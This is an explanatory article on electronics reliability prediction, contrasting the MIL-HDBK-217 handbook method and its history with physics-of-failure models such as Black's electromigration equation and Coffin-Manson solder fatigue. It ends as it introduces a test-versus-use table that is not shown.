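# Physics of failure and handbook methods in reliability prediction

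## Reliability prediction and the history of MIL-HDBK-217

Reliability prediction means estimating, before a product is used in the field, how often or when it will fail. It developed in American military electronics in the 1950s, and engineers have disputed how to do it since the early 1960s. In a handbook method, an engineer looks up a failure rate for each part in a published collection of field and test data, multiplies it by adjustment factors and adds the results together. Engineers who use physics of failure instead model the processes that break a given part under given loads, such as the fatigue cracking of a solder joint. The best-known handbook is MIL-HDBK-217, *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment*, which the US Department of Defense first issued in the early 1960s and last amended in 1995.

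Both methods meet a practical need. The buyer of a radar, for example, has to decide how many spares to order, whether to pay for a back-up unit and what warranty to ask for while the radar exists only as drawings or a handful of prototypes. *Revamping MIL-HDBK-217* (Bechtold, 2008), written by a reliability engineer at Boeing, adds maintenance schedules and cost comparisons between designs to the decisions that depend on a predicted failure rate.

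### Failure rates and what they mean

In the late 1950s a Defense Department panel, the Advisory Group on the Reliability of Electronic Equipment (AGREE), defined a system's reliability as its probability of performing its intended function without failure for a given time under given conditions. *Reliability is a new science* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) credits the panel with distinguishing reliability from a product's quality at delivery.

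The reliability R(t) is the probability that a unit still works at age t. The hazard rate h(t) is the chance that a unit which has survived to age t fails in the next short interval, divided by the length of that interval. In symbols, h(t) = −R′(t)/R(t). The hazard rate generally changes as a unit ages, but MIL-HDBK-217 and most handbooks derived from it assume that it is constant. If h(t) is a constant λ, then R(t) = e^(−λt) and times to failure follow an exponential distribution, so a unit that has run for ten years is as likely to fail in the next day as a new one.

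The mean of the exponential distribution is 1/λ, which engineers call the mean time between failures, or MTBF. The name misleads many buyers. At t = 1/λ, the formula gives R = e^(−1), or about 0.37, so only about 37% of units survive to the MTBF, and half have failed by 69% of it. An MTBF of one million hours, or 114 years, means that 1,000 units running for a year would have about nine failures between them, not that any single unit will last a century. Because failure rates for single parts are small, manufacturers often quote them in FIT, the number of failures per billion device-hours. An MTBF of one million hours corresponds to 1,000 FIT.

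The Weibull distribution drops the assumption of a constant rate. Its survival function is R(t) = exp[−(t/η)^β], where η sets the time scale and β, the shape parameter, sets how the hazard rate moves with age: h(t) = (β/η)(t/η)^(β−1). With β below 1 the hazard rate falls, as it does when weak units fail early and leave the sound ones behind. With β equal to 1 it stays constant and the exponential distribution returns. With β above 1 it rises, which is the signature of wear-out. (Engineers call the sequence of falling, flat and rising rates over a product's life the bathtub curve.)

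The shape matters even when two parts have the same mean life. Suppose both have a mean life of ten years, but one has a constant hazard rate and the other wears out with β = 3. In the first year, 9.5% of the constant-hazard units fail, compared with fewer than 0.1% of the units that wear out. By year fifteen, 22% of the constant-hazard units still work, but only 9% of the others do. A buyer who knows only the mean cannot tell these two cases apart, although they require quite different stocks of spares.

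Testing reliable equipment before purchase is seldom a practical substitute for prediction, because demonstrating a low failure rate takes too many hours. Suppose that a set of units runs for T hours in total without a failure. At a constant failure rate λ, the probability of that outcome is e^(−λT). The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of λ that makes this probability 5%, so e^(−λT) = 0.05 and λ = ln(20)/T, or about 3/T. If ten prototypes each run for six weeks without failure, they accumulate roughly 10,000 hours, and the 95% lower limit on their MTBF is only about 3,300 hours. To show that a part has a rate below 100 FIT, a manufacturer needs 30 million failure-free hours, which means testing 1,000 parts for nearly three and a half years. The calculation also assumes that the failure rate is constant, so that hours from different units can be pooled, and that the test conditions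 match those of use.

### From vacuum tubes to the first handbook

The problem became urgent during the Second World War. According to the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1*, 60% of the airborne equipment that the United States shipped to the Far East arrived damaged, half of the spares and equipment in storage became unserviceable before use, and the electronic gear on bombers ran without trouble for no more than 20 hours. Between 60% and 75% of the vacuum tubes in communications sets were failing. Factory quality control did not solve the problem because, as Li and colleagues note, parts that had passed strict inspection still varied widely in how long they lasted in service.

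A second difficulty came from the number of parts. Robert Lusser, working on missiles, expressed the reliability of a system as the product of the reliabilities of its independent components. If a system has 1,000 parts that must all work, and each has a 99.9% chance of surviving a mission, the system has only a 37% chance of surviving it. The rule also helps explain the appeal of the constant failure rate. When each part follows the exponential distribution, multiplying the survival probabilities amounts to adding the failure rates, since e^(−λ₁t) × e^(−λ₂t) = e^(−(λ₁+λ₂)t). An engineer could then calculate the failure rate of a whole radio from a parts list and a table of rates.

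In November 1956 the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), a major maker of tubes, released TR-1100, *Reliability Stress Analysis for Electronic Equipment*, a report with mathematical models for the failure rates of components. The trade magazine Electronics Cooling traces MIL-HDBK-217 back to this report through a *Reliability Notebook* that the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center published in October 1959. In a company publication, RCA (1969) boasted that its prediction techniques had become the standard for the Defense Department and industry.

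Procurement agencies wanted a single prediction method because they had to compare bids. If each supplier predicted reliability from its own data, an agency could not check a prediction against its requirement or compare two competing designs. A common table of failure rates would allow the comparison even if the rates were wrong, provided that they were wrong in the same way for every supplier. Most later criticism of the handbook concerned its accuracy, which was only part of what the agencies wanted.

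Bechtold dates the first edition of MIL-HDBK-217 to 1961, but a government catalogue entry for the second edition, the Department of Defense's *Military standardization handbook* (1965), dates the edition it replaced to 8 August 1962. The catalogue date is probably more reliable. The first edition gave point estimates of failure rates, which its compilers obtained by fitting a line through field data. The handbook quickly became successful. *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015), an appendix to a National Research Council report, describes an unwelcome side effect of this success: because contracts often cited the handbook, contractors had little freedom to use anything else, and other sources of failure rates gradually disappeared.

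Also in 1962, the Rome centre and the IIT Research Institute sponsored the first symposium on the physics of failure. In 1961 engineers at Bell Laboratories had already found that the Arrhenius equation, which describes how chemical reaction rates rise with temperature, could estimate the life of semiconductor devices. From about this time the field had two separate groups, described in Denson's *The history of reliability prediction* (1998). Systems engineers specified, allocated, predicted and demonstrated reliability, while other engineers and scientists identified and modelled the physical causes of failure. Denson, who worked at the IIT Research Institute, judged that engineers had used reliability predictions successfully for five decades as one element of a wider reliability programme.

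Peter, Das and Pecht take a much harsher view. Their affiliation is relevant because all three worked at the University of Maryland's Center for Advanced Life Cycle Engineering (CALCE), which develops physics-of-failure methods and software. Much of the available history of MIL-HDBK-217 comes from people who wanted to get rid of it. Their dates and technical details can mostly be checked against other documents, but their account of motives deserves more caution.

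### Revisions A to F

In the table below, the dates for revision F and its two notices come from the cover pages and foreword of the handbook, the Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1995). The dates for the first edition and revision A come from the catalogue entry, and the rest come from Peter and colleagues.

| Edition | Date | Main content or change |
|---|---|---|
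| 217 | 8 August 1962 | Point estimates of failure rates from field data |
| 217A | 1 December 1965 | One rate for all monolithic integrated circuits |
| 217B | July 1973 | RCA and Boeing models, which the Air Force simplified to fit the exponential distribution |
| 217C | 9 April 1979 | Repairs to the memory model |
| 217D | January 1982 | No technical change in format |
| 217E | 1986 or October 1987 | No technical change in format |
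| 217F | 2 December 1991 | New models for nine classes of microcircuit |
| 217F, Notice 1 | 10 July 1992 | Typographical corrections |
| 217F, Notice 2 | 28 February 1995 | Revised models for many parts; "guidance only" status |

Peter and colleagues give both years for 217E, one in their text and the other in their table of revisions. The same table dates 217F to December 1995, four years after the date on the handbook's cover. The document published in 1995 was Notice 2, which appeared in February.

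Revision A assigned every monolithic integrated circuit (a circuit on a single chip) the same rate of 0.4 failures per million hours, regardless of its function, manufacturer or operating environment. That is 400 FIT, or an MTBF of 285 years. Electronics Cooling interprets the single figure as a sign that the compilers cared more about standardisation than about accuracy and science. A more charitable explanation is that integrated circuits were new in 1965 and nobody had much field experience of them. Either way, the figure was a placeholder that could not help a designer choose between two chips.

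Revision B might have brought physics of failure into the handbook. The Rome centre, which had helped to sponsor the symposium on physics of failure, took over the handbook from the Navy, and researchers developed new models for it that drew on physical causes. These were rejected as too complex and unrealistic, and the Air Force published simplified models with constant failure rates instead. Peter and colleagues consider the rejection poor engineering practice, but a later episode they describe makes it easier to understand. In the late 1980s the handbook's developers tried to measure a chip's complexity by counting its gates and transistors. When the counts grew too large to be useful, they turned to models that needed the density of defects on the chip and the yield of the production line. Every bidder had to be able to apply the handbook, but manufacturers treated these figures as trade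 secrets, so the models were left out. By the same account, physics-of-failure models were left out for similar reasons.

The simplified models also drew criticism. In 1969, while a draft of 217B was in circulation, an engineer named Codier called the traditional prediction "a flimsy house of cards". He argued that the failure rates were faulty and that the compilers were trying to correct them with stress and environment factors whose values nobody could establish. The draft proposed up to five such constants for a single part and listed 23 factors that affected a forecast's accuracy.

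The memory model in 217B then produced the most quoted number in the handbook's history. The model suited random-access memory chips of 4K, which hold about four thousand bits. Extrapolated to a 64K chip, sixteen times larger, it gave an MTBF of 13 seconds. That is 277 failures an hour, or some 700 million times the rate that 217A had assigned to every integrated circuit. Chips of 64K were common by then, according to Electronics Cooling, and in real use they lasted longer by many orders of magnitude. (The table in the appendix sets the result beside 217C, but the text of the appendix and the magazine both attribute it to the model in 217B, and 217C followed as what Peter and colleagues call a "band aid".)

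The data behind a fitted curve constrain it only over the range they cover, and memory chips moved beyond that range within a few years. The 13-second figure is weak evidence of how well 217B did for the parts it had been fitted to, and any engineer who saw it would have rejected it. A tenfold error in the same direction would have been harder to notice, and it would have counted against a newer and better chip in every comparison. Peter and colleagues suspect that the handbook penalised new parts in this way when engineers had to use the entry for the nearest older one.

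The method spread despite these troubles. In the 1980s the telephone and motor industries wrote their own versions for their equipment and kept the constant failure rates. Revision F was a serious attempt to catch up with the chip makers' technology. It covered logic circuits of up to 60,000 gates, memories of up to one million bits and microprocessors of up to 32 bits, with a separate model for devices with more gates. It also cut the number of environment categories from 27 to 14. Its introductory letter included a promise of periodic reviews to keep the handbook complete and current.

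### The freeze

In 1994 William Perry, the Secretary of Defense, issued a memorandum titled "Specifications & Standards – A New Way of Doing Business", which told the armed services to prefer commercial standards to military ones. The Department cancelled many of its own standards. Denson, quoted by Peter and colleagues, reported that the reformers singled out MIL-HDBK-217 as the only standard that "required priority action", because it stood in the way of commercial processes and drove up the cost of acquisitions. These complaints were about procurement. The reformers objected to the handbook because it bound contractors to one method, and they would have had reason to object even if its predictions had been good.

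Notice 2 to revision F, dated 28 February 1995, carried a warning on its cover that the handbook was now for guidance only. If a contract cited it as a requirement, the contractor did not have to comply. The cover of revision F had no such warning when the Department of Defense first issued it. Before the notice was printed, the chairman of the Defense Standards Improvement Council wrote to the Rome laboratory to require one across the cover "in BIG BOLD BLACK LETTERS". The notice also revised the models for resistors, capacitors, relays and connectors, and added one for the solder joints of surface-mounted parts. These were the last technical changes to be published. Bechtold writes that the Department stopped updating the handbook and looked to industry bodies for better methods.

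The Army objected to the predictions themselves. In 1995 Gilbert Decker, the Assistant Secretary responsible for research, development and acquisition, barred MIL-HDBK-217 from the requirements in the Army's requests for proposals. According to the wording McLeish quotes, the handbook had proved unreliable and could lead to "erroneous and misleading reliability predictions". PCB007 Magazine (2018) reports that the same policy called for reliability requirements with stated uncertainties, for definitions of failure and for the conditions equipment would meet over its life. The Army has since strongly encouraged physics-of-failure analysis, and its analysts carry it out for contractors and programme managers, according to I-Connect007's *Improving Reliability in the Next Generation of US Army Platforms*.

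Reliability allocations for the Army's Comanche helicopter were based on the handbook's approach, in which lower steady temperatures mean fewer failures. The allocations led designers to cap the temperature inside the electronic devices at 65 °C. To meet the cap, the specification at one time called for cooling the rails that held the electronics to as low as −40 °C. The resulting temperature swings were known to cause standing water and additional failure mechanisms. According to Electronics Cooling, the source of this account, the programme later made slight changes but could not recover the cost of the delay. The magazine advocates physics of failure and gives no failure counts, so the case is evidence that the approach distorted the design, but it does not establish a measured loss of reliability.

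Part of the automotive industry moved in the same direction. Electronics Cooling names Delco and Ford among the companies whose studies provided evidence against the traditional approach, and Peter and colleagues list the automotive version of the handbook as cancelled.

Engineers elsewhere continued to use MIL-HDBK-217. Starting in 2004, the Crane division of the Naval Surface Warfare Center surveyed 1,900 commercial electronic items offered to military buyers. Only 437 had a published prediction that could be traced to its source, and 167 of those (38%) were based on the handbook. Bechtold, who chaired an industry working group on the problem, found that most companies had added private correction factors to the frozen rates. Predictions from different suppliers were therefore no longer comparable, although procurement agencies had wanted the handbook to provide a common basis for comparison.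 Electronics Cooling and Peter and colleagues argue that its predictions were never suitable for comparing designs. Bechtold's group proposed an agreed set of corrections. One changed the quality factor for commercial integrated circuits from 10 to 1, which cut their predicted failure rate tenfold, because commercial parts had improved so much since 1995. Eighteen years after the Army's policy, Jais, Werner and Das (2013), two of them from the Army's own systems analysis agency, still criticized the handbook's use in *Reliability Predictions*, which they subtitled "Continued Reliance on a Misleading Approach".

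In December 2007 the Defense Standardization Program Office directed Crane to write a complete revision, to be called 217G. Crane called for participants the following month and hoped to finish by the end of 2009, but no revision appeared by then. PCB007 Magazine reported in August 2018 that the handbook had not been updated since 1995 and that the effort to bring reliability physics into it was "minimal". *A critique of reliability prediction techniques for avionics applications*, a survey from about the same time, also gives 1995 as the year of the last update and lists the handbook as active. In 1998 the Department issued the *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook*, which is a guide to running a reliability programme and does not replace 217F. Like 217F, it is for guidance only.

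PCB007 Magazine called the revision a "hot potato" within the Department and also described practical obstacles. Such a handbook needs failure reports from the field, and the Department had no good way to collect them across its programmes. It also knew little about the conditions its equipment was exposed to. A fighter aircraft may stand in storage by the sea, wait for days on a desert airfield and then fly for one hour under extreme stress, and a failure report without that history is of limited use for fitting a failure rate. Some critics, including Peter and colleagues, opposed any new edition because they considered the approach beyond repair. Programme offices still used the old edition in 2018 to decide how many spare parts to buy with a new weapon system, and corrected the numbers once the equipment had begun to fail.

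## How a handbook prediction works and the case for it

A MIL-HDBK-217 prediction can be calculated in a spreadsheet. The handbook's tables took far more work, because their compilers had to extract the rates and factors from patchy records of field and test failures.

### How the rates are made

In the procedure Peter and colleagues describe, an analyst collects failure records and any details they contain about the parts and their use: the type of device, its package, the screening it passed before delivery, the ambient temperature and the electrical stress. The analyst checks how strongly the failure rate correlates with each variable. A stepwise linear regression then adds the relevant variables one at a time and estimates a coefficient for each. The coefficients supply the adjustment factors, which engineers write as π with a subscript.

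Many records are incomplete, but data are too scarce to discard them. The analyst may therefore add a "missing" category to each variable and fit a coefficient for it. Parts with no recorded temperature are presumably a mixture of hot and cool ones, so their coefficient should fall among those for the known temperatures. If it falls well outside that range, the data are inadequate for estimating a temperature factor and the analyst needs more records. This check detects only large problems. If the units that kept poor records also maintained their equipment poorly, the "missing" category would absorb some of the effect of bad maintenance, and the regression would not reveal it.

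The fitted rates apply to operating equipment. According to the Department of Defense, they cover parts that fail outright and parts that drift permanently out of tolerance. For equipment in storage, an engineer can estimate a rate by removing the operating stresses from the formula. Peter and colleagues object that this extends the fit beyond the conditions in which the data were gathered. The objection matters for a weapon that spends most of its life in a depot. The handbook assumes constant failure rates for everything except motors, whose rate rises with age.

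### Parts count and parts stress

The handbook contains two methods, which suit different stages of a design. The parts-count method needs only the number of parts of each type, their quality level and the environment in which the equipment will work. For n types of part, the predicted rate is

λ = Σ Nᵢ λ_G,ᵢ π_Q,ᵢ

where Nᵢ is the number of parts of type i, λ_G,ᵢ is a generic failure rate for that type in the chosen environment and π_Q,ᵢ is its quality factor. Microcircuits also take a factor for how long the type has been in production. An engineer can complete such a prediction while writing a bid.

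The parts-stress method requires a nearly finished design, with a temperature and an electrical load for every part. The Department of Defense notes that the parts-count method usually gives a higher failure rate. A design's predicted reliability therefore tends to improve when engineers switch from parts count to parts stress, even if the hardware hasn't changed.

For a logic chip or microprocessor, the parts-stress formula in 217F is

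λ_p = (C₁π_T + C₂π_E) π_Q π_L failures per million hours.

The table below defines each term, with values for a digital CMOS gate array, a common type of logic chip.

| Term | What it represents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ | Complexity of the die (the silicon itself) | 0.010 up to 100 gates; 0.020 up to 1,000; 0.29 for 30,001 to 60,000 |
| C₂ | Package, by type and number of pins | 0.011 for 24 pins and 0.048 for 64 pins in a glass-sealed ceramic package |
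| π_T | Temperature at the chip's junctions | 0.29 at 50 °C |
| π_E | Environment | 0.5 in a controlled room; 2.0 in a fixed ground installation; 8.0 in an unoccupied bay of a fighter; 220 when fired from a cannon |
| π_Q | Quality, judged by screening | 0.25 for the highest military class; 1.0 for class B; 10 for commercial or unknown screening |
| π_L | Years the type has been in production | 2.0 for a brand-new type, falling to 1.0 after two years |

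Temperature multiplies only the die term and environment multiplies only the package term. One consequence appears in an example from the handbook, in which the Department of Defense works out the rate of a CMOS timing chip in the crew area of a cargo aircraft. The chip has 1,000 transistors, which count as 250 gates, and a 24-pin package. Its junctions run at 50 °C. The manufacturer's screening tests earn 80 points on a scale in the handbook, which gives π_Q = 2 + 87/80, or about 3.1. With π_E at 4.0 for the aircraft, the calculation is

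λ_p = (0.020 × 0.29 + 0.011 × 4.0) × 3.1 × 1.0 = 0.15 failures per million hours,

or 150 FIT. The package accounts for 88% of that rate. If the junctions ran hot enough to triple π_T, the chip's predicted rate would rise by only 23%.

The C₁ values also favour putting more functions on one chip. Ten chips with 100 gates each have a combined C₁ of 0.10, whereas one chip with 1,000 gates has a C₁ of 0.020 and needs one package instead of ten.

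### A worked board

One example is a small control board in a fixed ground installation, with every part at 50 °C. It carries four of the timing chips, ten 0.1-microfarad ceramic capacitors, two 18-microfarad tantalum capacitors and twenty film resistors. The capacitors run at half their rated voltage, and each resistor dissipates an eighth of a watt, half its rating. The chips are class B and the other parts are grade M, a military grade. Both have a quality factor of 1.0.

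The formula for capacitors and resistors is simpler than the one for chips. It multiplies a base rate by several factors. For capacitors, these factors cover temperature, capacitance, voltage stress, series resistance, quality and environment, in that order. For resistors, they cover temperature, power, power stress, quality and environment. The calculation below uses values for these parts from the tables of Notice 2 and gives results in failures per million hours.

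| Part and number | Calculation for one part | One part | All parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing chip (4) | (0.020 × 0.29 + 0.011 × 2.0) × 1.0 × 1.0 | 0.0278 | 0.111 |
| Ceramic capacitor (10) | 0.00099 × 2.9 × 0.81 × 1.6 × 1.0 × 1.0 × 10 | 0.0372 | 0.372 |
| Tantalum capacitor (2) | 0.00040 × 1.6 × 1.9 × 1.0 × 1.0 × 1.0 × 10 | 0.0122 | 0.024 |
| Film resistor (20) | 0.0037 × 1.3 × 0.44 × 1.2 × 1.0 × 4.0 | 0.0102 | 0.203 |
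| **Total** | | | **0.711** |

The total for the parts alone is 711 FIT, which corresponds to an MTBF of 1.4 million hours, or about 160 years. A full prediction would add the bare board, its solder joints and its connectors from separate models. The Department warns reviewers that many predictions are too optimistic because they omit these items.

More than half of the predicted failures come from the ceramic capacitors and fewer than a sixth from the chips. The method is meant to supply this kind of information, which a designer might not have guessed. Changing one condition at a time produces the following results.

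| Condition | Total rate | MTBF |
|---|---|---|
| Original board | 0.711 | 1.4 million hours (160 years) |
| All parts at 80 °C | 1.52 | 660,000 hours (75 years) |
| Unoccupied bay of a fighter, still 50 °C | 3.75 | 270,000 hours (30 years) |
| Commercial parts | 7.11 | 140,000 hours (16 years) |
| Class S chips and grade S passive parts | 0.046 | 22 million hours (2,500 years) |

The row for 80 °C uses a π_T of 0.84 for the chips, calculated from the value at 50 °C with the Arrhenius equation. The extra 30 °C roughly doubles the predicted rate. Quality grade matters far more than temperature on this board, although the Department calls temperature the biggest driver of part failure rates in the handbook's checklist for reviewers. At the same temperature, the circuit's predicted rate is 155 times higher with commercial parts than with grade S parts.

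The grade of the military resistors and capacitors in this example reflects life tests that the specification requires, while a chip's grade reflects which screening tests the manufacturer performed. A commercial part gets a factor of 10 whether it is poor or its maker simply did not follow the military procedures. The correction Bechtold's group proposed for commercial integrated circuits would reduce the total for the all-commercial board by only 14%, because the resistors and capacitors would keep their factor of 10.

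### What the method is good for

Defenders of the handbook argue mainly that its predictions are useful for comparing designs. A designer has to choose between layouts before either exists, and the Department describes the prediction as one measure of their relative worth, to be weighed with other considerations. The comparison can also be right when the rates are wrong, because if every rate were four times too high, two designs would still be in the right order.

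That tolerance depends on the errors being similar for different types of part. Suppose a rival version of the board uses five fewer ceramic capacitors but needs four more chips. Its predicted failure rate is 0.636, about a tenth lower than the original's. If ceramic capacitors in fact fail at a fifth of the tabulated rate and the other entries are right, the original has a rate of 0.413 and the rival 0.487, so the original is the better design despite its higher predicted rate. A handbook can therefore be useful for comparing two versions of similar equipment but misleading when one design relies on a technology whose failure rates the handbook overstates. Field data are needed to show how common such reversals are.

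The parts-stress method can also reveal a part that a designer has overloaded, and for this the tables need to be right only about how the failure rate rises with load. For a solid tantalum capacitor, the voltage factor is 1.0 at half the rated voltage, 2.0 at 60%, 15 at 70% and 130 at 80%. If one of the two tantalum capacitors on the board ran at 80% of its rating, its predicted rate would be 1.58, more than twice that of all the original parts together. The advice to use a capacitor with a higher voltage rating would be the same even if the base rate were several times too high or too low, so this is probably the most robust defence of the method.

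Buyers value the handbook because they can use it to check a supplier's work. Nearly everything in the chip formula comes from a data sheet, a purchase order or a thermal analysis of the board: the number of gates and pins, the power, the package, the screening and the years in production. None of it is a trade secret, unlike the defect densities and production yields that earlier developers had wanted to use. The Department tells reviewers to recalculate in full the failure rates of a sample of each type of component, and to ask for supporting data when a contractor substitutes a rate from elsewhere. A small firm can make the same calculation as a large one. The parts-count method takes little time or money, but the Department concedes that the parts-stress method takes more of both because it needs so much design detail.

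Anyone can reproduce a handbook prediction, but a contractor can still manipulate the result. According to the reviewers' checklist, the usual ways are to assume a better quality level, a milder environment or a lower temperature. The Department itself observes that people who see the prediction only as a number to exceed can usually reach it "without any impact on the system". A competition may be fair enough if every bidder follows the same rules and a reviewer enforces them. But if the required MTBF came from an operational need, such as how often a radar may be out of action, the predicted MTBF must also be close to the true one.

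Orders for spares also depend on the size of the predicted failure rate. Suppose an operator has 500 of the boards, each running for 5,000 hours a year. At the predicted rate, the boards would have a total of 1.8 failures a year, and four spares would last the year with a probability of about 97%. If the true rate were four times higher, that probability would be only 16%. This fourfold error, which did not change the ranking of designs, would probably leave the operator short of boards. A wrong prediction does most harm in the first purchase, when operators have no other information, because they can correct later orders from experience.

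A maintenance planner needs only the relative probability that each unit is at fault to decide which one a technician should inspect first or where to place a built-in test circuit. But labour and repair budgets, like the number of spares needed, depend on the total number of failures.

Safety analysts use failure rates to estimate the probability of each way a system can fail, and this step can magnify errors in the rates. If a function is lost only when two independent channels both fail during a mission of length t, and each channel has a failure rate λ and a small failure probability of about λt, the probability of losing the function is about (λt)². A rate that is four times too low then makes this probability 16 times too low, or 64 times too low with three channels. Deciding whether to fit a back-up unit, which the Department lists among the purposes of prediction, depends on the same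 calculation.

The Department warns in the handbook that the models are estimates that hold for the devices and conditions covered by the data, and that extending them beyond the tabulated temperatures and stresses is "completely invalid". Because operators, maintenance practices and definitions of failure affect the failure rate that a user observes, a prediction "should never be assumed to represent the expected field reliability". Seymour Morris of the Rome Laboratory, the handbook's named contact for corrections, also conceded in 1990 that the handbook does not predict field reliability well in absolute terms.

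Most of the defenders consider these concessions harmless. The Department argues that none of the uses it lists requires the prediction to match the field. That is true of choosing between designs and finding overstressed parts, but the list also includes judging whether a component has too many reported failures, which requires a reasonably accurate expected number. The probabilities in a safety analysis also depend on reasonably accurate predictions. The list does not include buying spares, so the programme offices that still used the handbook to do so in 2018 were using it for a purpose its publisher had not claimed.

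### The handbook in use

The Jiangmen Underground Neutrino Observatory (JUNO), a particle detector in southern China, is an example of absolute use. Its engineers worked to a target of 95 FIT, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 0.5% over six years. They used 217F as the baseline and FIDES, a newer handbook that also draws on physical models, as a cross-check. A second method was sensible because they were comparing the prediction with a fixed target, not with the prediction for a rival design, where shared errors could cancel. However, Peter and colleagues count FIDES among the descendants of MIL-HDBK-217 that use some form of constant failure rate, so agreement between the two handbooks would be little evidence about wear-out.

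Such a verdict can depend heavily on a single factor, the grade of the parts. If the target were 95 FIT, the worked board would fail with grade M parts and class B chips (711 FIT) but pass with the highest grades in the example (46 FIT).

In a 2008 survey, 80% of respondents still used MIL-HDBK-217, thirteen years after its last technical change. Crane found that 38% of the traceable predictions for commercial items used it, but the survey figure counts engineers who use the handbook for even one task, including those at firms whose published predictions mostly come from other sources. NAVSEA, the US Navy's command for ships and their systems, also adopted Notice 2 as a guideline in its guidance on microcircuits. Widespread use is good evidence that engineers found the method convenient and that customers accepted it, but much weaker evidence of accuracy, since a buyer who wants a prediction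 in a familiar form will get one whether or not the equipment later fails at the predicted rate.

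## How physics of failure works and the case for it

The handbook prediction of 711 FIT for the small control board did not include how any part would fail. An engineer who uses physics of failure starts by asking which process could break each part, how fast that process runs under service loads, and how much its speed varies between copies of the same part. The result is a distribution of times to failure for a particular place on the board, such as the corner solder joint of one chip.

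### The five steps

Peter and colleagues divide the work into five steps:

1. Identify the possible failure mechanisms, the failure modes they would produce and the sites where they could act.
2. Choose a model for each mechanism and list the inputs it requires.
3. Find out, where possible, how much each input varies.
4. Compute the reliability of the product as a function of time.
5. Accept the design if that reliability stays at or above the required value for the required period, and otherwise change it.

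The first step depends on a description of the loads. According to Electronics Cooling, a designer starts with a broad class of service, such as aerospace or office equipment, and narrows it to specific temperatures, humidities, vibrations and shocks, either specified by the customer or measured. The designer then calculates, usually with software, the mechanical, electrical, thermal and chemical stresses that these conditions produce at each point. A single overload can break a part at once, but lower stresses can also damage it over years, and most of the models concern this gradual damage.

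For the fourth step, Electronics Cooling describes a shortcut. The engineer calculates a time to failure for every mechanism and takes the shortest as the product's time to failure. This is a good way to find what to redesign, but it overestimates the product's reliability when many sites have similar lives, because small chances of failure add up over many parts, as Lusser's product rule shows.

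### Electromigration

The electrons that carry current through a metal line on a chip collide with the metal's atoms and push some of them along the line. Where more atoms leave than arrive, a void opens, and it can grow until it cuts the line. Where atoms pile up, they form a bump called a hillock. In 1966 Motorola, IBM, Texas Instruments and Fairchild independently found cracks in the aluminium lines of their integrated circuits, and the problem threatened the microelectronics industry. J. R. Black, an engineer at Motorola, investigated the cracks and derived an equation for how long a line lasts.

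Rovitto reproduces the derivation in *Electromigration Reliability Issue in Interconnects for Three-Dimensional Integration Technologies*. It begins with the rate R_m at which the electrons move metal:

R_m = F P N_e N_a Σ

Here F is a constant, P is the momentum that an electron delivers in a collision, N_e is the number of electrons passing through a unit volume of metal each second, N_a is the number of ions per cubic centimetre with enough thermal energy to move, and Σ is the target area that an ion presents to the electrons. Black then wrote each quantity in terms of things that an engineer can measure or estimate:

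- P = eρj p_f/v, where e is the electron's charge, ρ the metal's resistivity, j the current density (current divided by the line's cross-section), p_f the average distance an electron travels between collisions and v its average speed.
- N_e = j/e.
- N_a = F₁ exp(−E_a/k_BT), where F₁ contains diffusion constants, E_a is the energy an ion needs to leave its place (the activation energy), k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature of the metal.
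- R_m = F₂wt/MTTF, where F₂ is another constant, w and t are the line's width and thickness, and MTTF is the mean time to failure. A thicker or wider line lasts longer because more metal has to move before it breaks.

Substituting these into the first equation and collecting the constants into a single A gives Black's equation:

1/MTTF = A j² exp(−E_a/k_BT)

The current density is squared because it affects both the number of electrons and the momentum each one delivers. Halving the current density therefore makes the line last four times as long at the same temperature. If the designer halves it by doubling the line's width, the derivation predicts that the line will last eight times as long, because A also contains the cross-section and twice as much metal has to move. Black's experiments on groups of identical aluminium stripes confirmed the inverse-square dependence on current density.

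However, the rate at which a current moves atoms is proportional to the current density, not to its square, so the derivation does not explain why the equation fit Black's data well. In 1971 Blair replaced the exponent 2 with an adjustable n, and later experiments generally gave values between 1 and 2. With n = 1, halving the current density only doubles the life. Rovitto describes the equation as semi-empirical, meaning that theory supplies its form and measurements supply its constants. Half a century after Black, Tu and Gusak (2019) justified n = 2 with an argument about the entropy that the process generates. Engineers had used the equation throughout that time without agreeing on why it worked, and Rovitto notes that its validity became controversial as circuits shrank and new metals were introduced.

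Black's equation also assigns a finite life to every line, although some lines never fail by electromigration. As atoms pile up at one end of a line, mechanical stress builds up and pushes them back. Rovitto derives the condition for the two flows to cancel, known as the Blech condition. It can be written as

jl = Ω_a Δσ/(|Z*| e ρ)

where l is the length of the line, Ω_a the volume of an atom, Δσ the difference in stress between the ends and Z* a number that measures how strongly the current pushes on an ion. The largest stress that the metal can bear sets an upper limit on the product of current density and length. Below that limit the back-flow stops the damage. A line half as long can carry twice the current density before it is at risk, so a chip designer can choose line lengths that prevent the failure altogether. MIL-HDBK-217's chip formula contains neither the current density nor the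 length of any line.

### Solder fatigue

Most materials expand when they warm up, but by different amounts. Silicon expands by 2.6 parts per million for each degree Celsius, while a typical circuit board expands by about 16. Suppose a solder joint sits 10 mm from the centre of a silicon chip mounted directly on such a board. If both warm by 100 °C, the board below the joint moves outward by 16 micrometres and the silicon above it by 2.6, so the top and bottom of the joint shift 13.4 micrometres relative to each other. For a joint 0.2 mm high, that is a shear strain of 6.7%. The real strain is somewhat smaller because the board and the chip also deform. Cooling reverses the movement. Repeated heating and cooling eventually crack the solder, just as repeated bending breaks a paper clip.

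The Coffin-Manson relation connects the number of cycles to failure, N, with the strain in each cycle:

N = C(Δγ)^(−n)

Δγ is the range of inelastic strain, the part of the deformation that does not spring back, and C and n are material constants. For solder, n is roughly 2, so halving the strain gives about four times as many cycles to failure. The corner joints of a large package usually fail first because they are farthest from its centre, so they move the most and undergo the most strain.

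Applying the relation directly requires an estimate of the strain in the joint. Norris and Landzberg (1969), in *Reliability of Controlled Collapse Interconnections*, a paper from IBM about the solder bumps that connect a chip to its base, gave engineers a way to avoid that calculation when they compare a test with normal use. Their formula assumes that the strain is proportional to the temperature swing, and it has two further terms, one for the frequency of the cycles and one for the peak temperature. With the classic constants for solder containing lead, the acceleration factor is

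AF = N_use/N_test = (ΔT_test/ΔT_use)^1.9 × (f_use/f_test)^(1/3) × exp[1414(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

where ΔT is the temperature swing, f the number of cycles a day and T the peak temperature in kelvins. The table applies it to a test that cycles between 0 and 100 °C 48 times a day and a product that cycles between 20 and 60 °C twice a day.

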